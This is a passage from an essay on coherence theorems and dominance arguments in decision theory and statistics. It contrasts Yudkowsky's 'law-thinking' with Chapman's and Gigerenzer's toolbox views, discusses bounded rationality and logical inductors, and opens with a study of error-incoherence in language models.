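In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) instead put each question to a model repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and divided its error into *bias*, which comes from its average answer being wrong, and *variance*, which comes from its answers differing from that average. They call the share of the error due to variance "error-incoherence". If the right answer is 0, a model that always answers 3 has a squared error of 9 and an error-incoherence of 0. A model that answers 1 half the time and −1 the other half has a squared error of only 1, but an error-incoherence of 1.

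Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence was higher when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, but the pattern also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

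In February 2026 RobertM argued in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, that error-incoherence has little to do with the ordinary meaning of coherence. A model that almost never makes a mistake could still score close to 1 if its few errors were inconsistent, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also thought that most of the experiments showed coherence staying the same or improving with size, and that none of them supported conclusions about superintelligence. The research team conceded in a reply that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results implied for AI safety. A later version of the paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence". Another post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that even the narrower measure combines failures with different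 causes and remedies.

Error-incoherence depends on variance, whereas incoherence in the theorems' sense means breaking an axiom. If the pizza eater went round her circle the same way every time, her choices would have no variance, but her circular preferences would still violate transitivity. An agent who tosses a coin between two options she likes equally has plenty of variance but breaks no axiom.

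Variance can still be a sign of a dominated strategy. If a model gives numerical estimates and the loss is squared error, always giving its average answer would remove the variance and leave only the bias, whatever the true value is. Hägele and colleagues tested a version of this with o4-mini. They collected 320 answers to each science question and averaged the model's probabilities over groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and the bias stayed the same. But averaging 32 answers takes 32 times as much computing, so a user with a small budget may not be able to use the better strategy.

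The bookmaker's guaranteed profit, which *Dutch Books for Language Models* measures, is closer to coherence in the theorems' sense.

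## A fact about every tool, or advice to use probabilities

The agents in the earlier sections lose in different ways, and the arguments against them need different assumptions.

| Agent | Inconsistency | Loss | Main premises | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza eater | Her preferences go in a circle | A penny in every state | She wants the penny and can't count on herself to keep to a plan | Not needed, but the options must come in a series |
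| Alice | No prices fit her trades | Less of some good and no more of any, in every state | She wants more of each good and can make part of a trade | Not needed |
| Ben | His credences break the rules of probability | 30 cents in every state | He trades at his credences, and the values of separate bets add up | A bookmaker, or nobody if he cares about accuracy |
| Nora | She plans not to conditionalize | 10 cents in every state | Exactly one result will occur, and her plan gives one response to each | A bookmaker, or nobody if she cares about accuracy |
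| Mira | Her preferences violate independence | A penny or two in every state | Both choices come in one sequence, and she doesn't keep to a plan | Somebody who offers the switch |
| Buyer | Her procedure is Bayes for no prior with full support | A higher expected loss in some state and a lower one in none | Losses are numbers, she can toss coins, and she goes by expected utility when chances are known | Not needed |
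| Clara | Her preferences have a gap | A dollar, but only if she makes both swaps | To force the loss: only what can still happen matters | Somebody who offers the swaps |

Clara's loss is possible but not certain, because she can refuse the second swap without going against any preference. Each of the other six follows a strategy that is worse, by their own preferences, accuracy scores or losses, than another they could have followed. The buyer may lose in only some states. In a finite problem, if no prior fits her procedure, some rival has a lower risk in every state. If the only priors that fit it give some states no probability, the rival may be better only in those states, as happened with the vendor who left her awning at home.

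The theorems about Alice, Ben and the buyer use the same mathematics. Either some set of weights fits everything the agent does, or some combination of the available options beats what she does. The weights are prices for Alice, probabilities for Ben and a prior for the buyer. To build the better combination, the agent may have to take a fraction of a trade, add one bet to another or toss a coin to choose between procedures. If she can't, her choices may be inconsistent without being dominated, as Alice's were when her trades were all-or-nothing.

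### Mazes and engines

Yudkowsky wrote *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* in response to a Twitter exchange about whether there is a single standard of good reasoning. David Chapman, a writer with a doctorate in artificial intelligence, had called rationality "a bag of tricks that are more-or-less applicable in different situations". Julia Galef, who writes about reasoning, thought one model was correct in theory. She said no single rule could approximate it in practice, but people could look for tricks that bring them closer to it, such as taking more small risks.

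Yudkowsky thought that people who argue about this often misunderstand each other. If a statistician says that Bayes's theorem gives the optimal update, a colleague who thinks in terms of tools takes her to be telling everyone to calculate Bayesian updates all the time, because he can't see what anyone would do with an ideal method except use it. She may suspect that he is being evasive when he recommends a method but denies that it is the right answer.

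His main comparison is with a maze. Every maze with a way through has at least one shortest path, but a walker at a junction doesn't know which branch is shorter. If her memory is poor, she may do best to keep her left hand on the wall, which gets her out as long as the walls connect the entrance to the exit. Suppose the owner of the maze truthfully tells her that the next right turn is on the shortest path. She may still be wise to turn left, because a single exception to her rule could leave her circling a detached block of walls forever. The shortest path still exists, though, and the difference in length between it and her route shows how much a better method could shorten her walk. Knowing this, she might write a phone app that maps the maze.

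The psychologist Jonathan Baron uses *normative* for a standard for judging decisions and *prescriptive* for advice that suits people with limited abilities. The shortest path is a normative standard for someone who wants a short walk, and the left-hand rule is prescriptive. Yudkowsky suggests going further and treating the shortest path as a fact. A person in a wheelchair may prefer a longer route without stairs, and a cyclist may prefer to ride around the outside, but these preferences don't change the length of any path.

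His other comparison is with heat engines. No engine that runs between two temperatures can be more efficient than a Carnot engine, an idealised design that nobody can build. If the heat source is at 600 kelvin and the surroundings are at 300, the limit is 1 − 300/600, or 50%. An engineer can't beat this limit by ignoring it. If her engine reaches only 35%, she can use the theory to look for losses to reduce, such as heat escaping from the combustion chamber.

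Yudkowsky reads the coherence theorems in the same way. He thinks the shallow reading is advice to use probabilities and expected utilities, and the deeper reading is a fact about every tool. The ratio rule dominates the chemist's 5% rule even if she has never heard of Bayes or a journal requires her to use 5%.

The maze makes the theorems look more decisive than they are. Length puts all routes in a single order, so there is a shortest one, but dominance usually leaves many strategies undominated. A walker who dislikes both distance and stairs is a closer comparison. For her, a route of 140 metres with one flight of stairs dominates a route of 150 metres with two. It does not dominate a route of 100 metres with four flights, and to choose between those she has to decide how many extra metres she would walk to avoid a flight of stairs. The buyer likewise has to weigh her risk with good lots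 against her risk with bad ones, and a prior sets the weights.

### What goes wrong if the theorems are advice

Someone who read the theorems as an instruction to calculate probabilities would misjudge many tools. The buyer who accepts a lot only when the sampled item is sound never calculates a probability, but no other procedure dominates hers.

Calculating probabilities doesn't guarantee coherence either. Suppose the chemist considers both errors equally bad. She could reproduce her 5% tests with Bayes's theorem by giving the null hypothesis a prior probability of 0.759 whenever the coin picks the noisy instrument and 0.195 whenever it picks the precise one. After each reading she would calculate a new probability and reject the less probable hypothesis. Her error rates would be the same as before, so the ratio rule would still dominate her procedure. When they know little about a quantity,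 many Bayesian statisticians choose its prior with a rule by Harold Jeffreys, which can also give different priors depending on the design of the experiment.

An undominated tool can also be a bad one. If a statistician estimates that all ten quantities equal 7, whatever the readings, no other procedure dominates hers. But the prior that fits her procedure assigns probability 1 to something nobody has reason to believe.

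Finally, Demski thinks an argument for Bayesian decision theory should point directly to why it matters, and that if it gives people a real reason to decide differently, it should also help to teach them. But they may learn only that a better strategy exists, without learning what it is. Statisticians knew that the positive-part James–Stein estimator was dominated long before Shao and Strawderman constructed an estimator that dominates it.

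Becoming coherent does not always make a person's credences more accurate. Ben's credences of 0.6 in heads and 0.7 in tails are incoherent because they add up to more than 1. If he lowers his credence in heads to 0.3 and keeps 0.7 in tails, he obeys the rules of probability, but his Brier penalty if the coin lands heads rises from 0.65 to 0.98. The theorem guarantees that some coherent credences are more accurate than his original ones whether the coin lands heads or tails, but he still has to find them.

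An observer can make a related mistake about agents who already behave well. The observer may find a prior that fits what the buyer did and conclude that she reasoned from it, but the prior may be only what Jessica Taylor, in her comment on bargaining, called "a rationalization".

Even a perfect fit doesn't settle what a person believes. Suppose the street vendor has a sister who rates the likelihood of events on a scale from 1 to 10. She gives rain a 3.7 and no rain a 7.3, so her ratings aren't probabilities. To value an act, she subtracts 1 from each rating, divides by 9, multiplies by the utility of the result and adds up. Umbrellas come to 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, as they did for the vendor, and the sisters will agree about every choice. The philosopher Lyle Zynda devised an example of this kind. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue that we can't use representation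 theorems to explain what degrees of belief are or to justify the rule that people should maximise expected utility.

### The case for a toolbox

Chapman's main complaint is that the theorems apply only after a problem has been formulated. In *How To Think Real Good* (2014), he lists what he has learned about solving problems, including that "there is no general method" and that formal tricks such as Bayesian statistics are only a tiny part of what people need. He considers probability a small, easy problem that has already been solved. He thinks the hard part is turning a vague difficulty into a problem that a formal method can handle, and that formulating a problem well is often most of the work of solving it. For example, a researcher looking for the cause of manic depression could hypothesize, for each grain of sand in the world, that this grain is the cause. Nobody could rule out these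 hypotheses one at a time, so the researcher has to decide which possibilities deserve attention before assigning any probabilities.

Chapman calls the skill of choosing, combining and inventing methods *meta-rationality*, and it is the subject of his unfinished book *In the Cells of the Eggplant*. In his newsletter, also called *Meta-rationality*, under the heading "Probability theory, understood meta-rationally", he recommends asking how and why to use probability in a given case, and whether another approach to uncertainty would be better.

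Yudkowsky gives a good example for the other side, a trading firm that assumes mortgages default independently because the mathematics is neater. To use invented numbers, suppose a security is backed by 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and investors lose money if more than 20 default. If defaults are independent, the chance of that is about 2 in 100 million. Now suppose there is a 4% chance of a housing crash, and each loan has a 50% chance of default in a crash and about a 3% chance otherwise. Each loan still has a 5% chance of default overall, but the chance that investors lose money is now about 4%. The firm's probabilities are coherent in both versions, so it could not have used a coherence theorem to discover that it had left the crash off its list of states.

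A defender of Bayesian methods can reply that the firm should have used everything it knew. In *The trouble with Bayes (draft)*, a former "hardcore Bayesian" asks how anyone would do this and reports finding no convincing example in the literature of a person encoding even a tiny portion of their beliefs in a prior. A full list of hypotheses would also have to include every logical connection between them. Building such a list takes time and money, and someone without one can't meet the theorem's conditions just by deciding to.

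Savage knew about this difficulty, and wrote that it is beyond anyone's power to plan even a picnic by considering every possible policy in every possible state. People therefore have to use what he called *small worlds*, which leave out most details. Someone deciding whether to buy a car, for example, treats owning it as an outcome, although it is a gamble on repairs, accidents and the price of fuel. Savage also noticed that preferences in a small world may satisfy all his axioms and still yield the wrong probabilities. Suppose a shopper thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, and an umbrella is worth twice as much to her in the rain. She will value "an umbrella if it rains" at twice "an umbrella if it stays dry". An observer who treats an umbrella as an outcome with a fixed utility will conclude that she gives rain a probability of 2/3.

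The epidemiologist Sander Greenland distrusts the word "optimal". Keith O'Rourke, in *Applying statistics in science will likely remain unreasonably difficult*, quotes Greenland's complaint that "the claimed optimality is itself deduced from dubious assumptions". Greenland thinks that people can learn a lot from formal models if they treat them as allegories for a largely unknown reality. They still have to judge how to translate the real problem into the model and the result back to the real problem. He also advises against rejecting a method merely because it is flawed, since it may be good enough for some purposes.

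In the discussion under the post, Greenland says that most of the medical articles he sees make at least one serious error in interpreting their own basic statistics, and that statistical inference may be too subtle for mass use. This matters when recommending a procedure, because a risk function describes how the procedure performs when carried out correctly. If half of all laboratories would misapply the better test, the dominated one might lead to fewer mistakes.

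The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Julian Marewski blame much bad research on the search for a universal method. In *Surrogate Science* (2015), they argue that textbooks merged rival schools of statistics into one mechanical procedure for finding significant results, and they warn that researchers could come to treat Bayesian inference as the next universal method. They would rather teach researchers to understand many tools and choose among them with judgement.

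Gigerenzer has often defended simple rules that ignore information, such as dividing one's savings equally among the available investments. Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal tested this rule against 14 more elaborate methods in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), and none was consistently better. They estimated that the standard method of optimising a portfolio would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal shares for 25 assets. This is good evidence against this method, but not against the theorems. The method treats noisy estimates of each asset's returns as if they were exact, which is close to the mistake of using plain readings in Stein's problem. An investor who shrank all the estimates to a common value would choose equal shares.

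Chapman also asked whether a normative theory is good if people can't achieve it, even in principle. The shortest path and the Carnot limit are useful because people can tell roughly how far they are from them and what stands in the way. The theorems sometimes provide similar guidance. The chemist can compare the rates at which she exchanges one error for the other on her two instruments, and use the difference to work out which cut-offs to move and in which direction. The trading firm had no such guidance, because a missing state doesn't show up as an inconsistency. For problems like the firm's, Chapman's advice to look hard at the formulation is more useful than any theorem in the table.

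### How universal the claim is

Yudkowsky's general claim is that incoherence "in way X" corresponds to dominance "in fashion Y". He said in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that the theorems form a very large family and that he didn't know even 5% of the variants. We can test the claim only after specifying X and Y, and each version has its own conditions. If X is "prices that no probabilities fit" and Y is "a set of bets at those prices that loses money in every state", the claim is a theorem for any finite set of events. If X is "not maximising expected utility" and Y is "following a dominated strategy", Clara and Mira are counterexamples as long as they keep to their plans.

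The claim also needs a fixed list of outcomes. Without one, an observer can excuse any behaviour by supposing that the agent wanted it. Yudkowsky says that the law holds whether or not the user minds being dominated, which is true once someone has specified what counts as a loss. Unlike the length of a path, which doesn't depend on the walker, a statistical tool's risk function depends on a loss function that someone has to choose.

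The rival strategy must be available, and it must still be better once other people react to it. Suppose a stranger offers Ben $1 out of $10 and proposes to keep the rest. If Ben refuses, both get nothing, so accepting looks better for him whatever else is true. But if people know that Ben accepts anything, everyone will offer him $1, while a reputation for refusing low offers might bring him $5. A policy of refusing low offers is dominated only if the offers would be the same either way. Demski has suggested that such bargaining shows why agents shouldn't always take an improvement that leaves nobody worse off, and that it might be the start of a non-Bayesian decision theory. The example could also be a reminder that the states in a dominance argument must not depend on what the agent chooses.

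Some critics would add that many tools don't work from a known list of possibilities. For example, when none of the models being compared is true, statisticians often recommend cross-validation, in which the researcher fits each model to part of the data and scores its predictions on the rest. A defender of the universal claim can still apply it to cross-validation by letting the states include every way the data could arise, not only those in the models.

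That reply works, but it leaves the law with much less content. A rival dominates a tool only if it is at least as good in *every* state, so each state we add is another chance for the tool to be better somewhere. This is why the buyer's coin toss was no longer dominated once the states included the sampled item, and why the chemist's 5% rule was not dominated when she tested two unrelated alloys. Cross-validation and its rivals all have risk functions over the enormous list of states, but nobody can write those functions down, and very few of the tools will be dominated.

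### When thinking has a cost

An engine reaches Carnot's efficiency limit only if it runs infinitely slowly, and then it delivers no power. In 1975 Frank Curzon and Boye Ahlborn calculated the efficiency of an idealised engine running at the speed that delivers the most power. Between 600 and 300 kelvin, that efficiency is 1 − √(300/600), or about 29%, compared with Carnot's limit of 50%. An engineer who cares about power needs both figures.

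The statistician I. J. Good, who had used Bayesian methods with Alan Turing to break German codes, made a similar distinction for decisions. *Type I* rationality means maximising expected utility as if thinking took no time or effort. *Type II* rationality takes that time and effort into account, and Good accepted that someone following it might sensibly use a method that isn't Bayesian.

Suppose Ben sees a randomly chosen six-digit odd number and has to state a probability that it is prime. His penalty is the squared error, plus 0.01 for every division he carries out. About 15.3% of these numbers are prime, and the share rises to about 33.5% among those not divisible by 3, 5 or 7.

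| Procedure | Average squared error | Average cost of dividing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce 0.153 at once | 0.130 | 0 | 0.130 |
| Try 3, 5 and 7, then announce 0 or 0.335 | 0.102 | 0.022 | 0.124 |
| Divide by primes until certain | 0 | More than 0.20 | More than 0.20 |

If divisions carried no penalty, the last procedure would dominate the other two, since its error is zero for every number. When divisions are penalized, none of the three dominates another. For example, on a multiple of 11 that 3, 5 and 7 don't divide, the total penalty is about 0.02 for announcing 0.153, 0.04 for dividing until certain, and about 0.14 for the middle procedure. On a multiple of 3, the total penalty is only 0.01 for each of the procedures that divide, and on a prime the middle procedure has the lowest total of the three.

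The middle procedure has the lowest total, although it leaves Ben with a credence of 0.335 in a claim that arithmetic has already settled. By the rules of probability, his credence should be 1 or 0, so he is incoherent. He is also dominated if we count every possible rule for pairing numbers with answers as a strategy, because one of those rules always gives the right answer. Yudkowsky counts strategies this way, since he says the law applies "whether or not you have the computing power to do any better". But if we count only the procedures that Ben can carry out, and include their costs, an undominated strategy can include incoherent credences. Whether the universal claim is true of people with limited time therefore depends on which strategies count as "available", as it did for Ulysses.

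Wald's theorem still applies if we treat each program that Ben might run as a procedure and add to its loss a penalty for running it. If there are finitely many programs and numbers, and Ben can toss coins to choose between programs, every undominated program minimises expected total loss for some prior over the numbers that might turn up. However, this is a prior for someone choosing a program before seeing the number, and it doesn't make Ben's credences coherent once he has seen it. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed a theory of this sort in 1995, in which an agent is *bounded optimal* if its program does at least as well as any other program that could run on the same machine.

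Choosing a program takes effort too. Working out the table above takes far longer than dividing a number by 3, 5 and 7, so if Ben faces the problem only once, he is better off without the table. He could also ask whether *that* decision was worth thinking about, and so on without end. At some point he has to stop and use his judgement, and Chapman and Gigerenzer think he should do that from the start.

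Researchers have recently tried to set standards that a reasoner with limited computing power can meet. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published an algorithm called a *logical inductor*, which assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and revises them as it works out more proofs. On any given day its probabilities may be incoherent, and a clever bookmaker could profit from them. But Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no trader whose strategy is quick to compute can make unlimited profits from it over time while risking only a limited amount. This standard is weaker than requiring that nobody can make a Dutch book against the reasoner, and a computer can meet it, although the algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

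Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the approach to decisions in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces a series of problems and considers hypotheses that each recommend an option and predict its reward. It must keep testing every hypothesis it can compute efficiently and follow those whose recommendations earn the predicted reward. Such an agent learns to value a lottery at its expected reward, even if the "lottery" depends on a remote digit of π that it can't calculate. A participant in *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, a dialogue on LessWrong, thinks theories like these look more frequentist than Bayesian. Their standards concern a method's record over many problems and don't guarantee how it will do on the next one.
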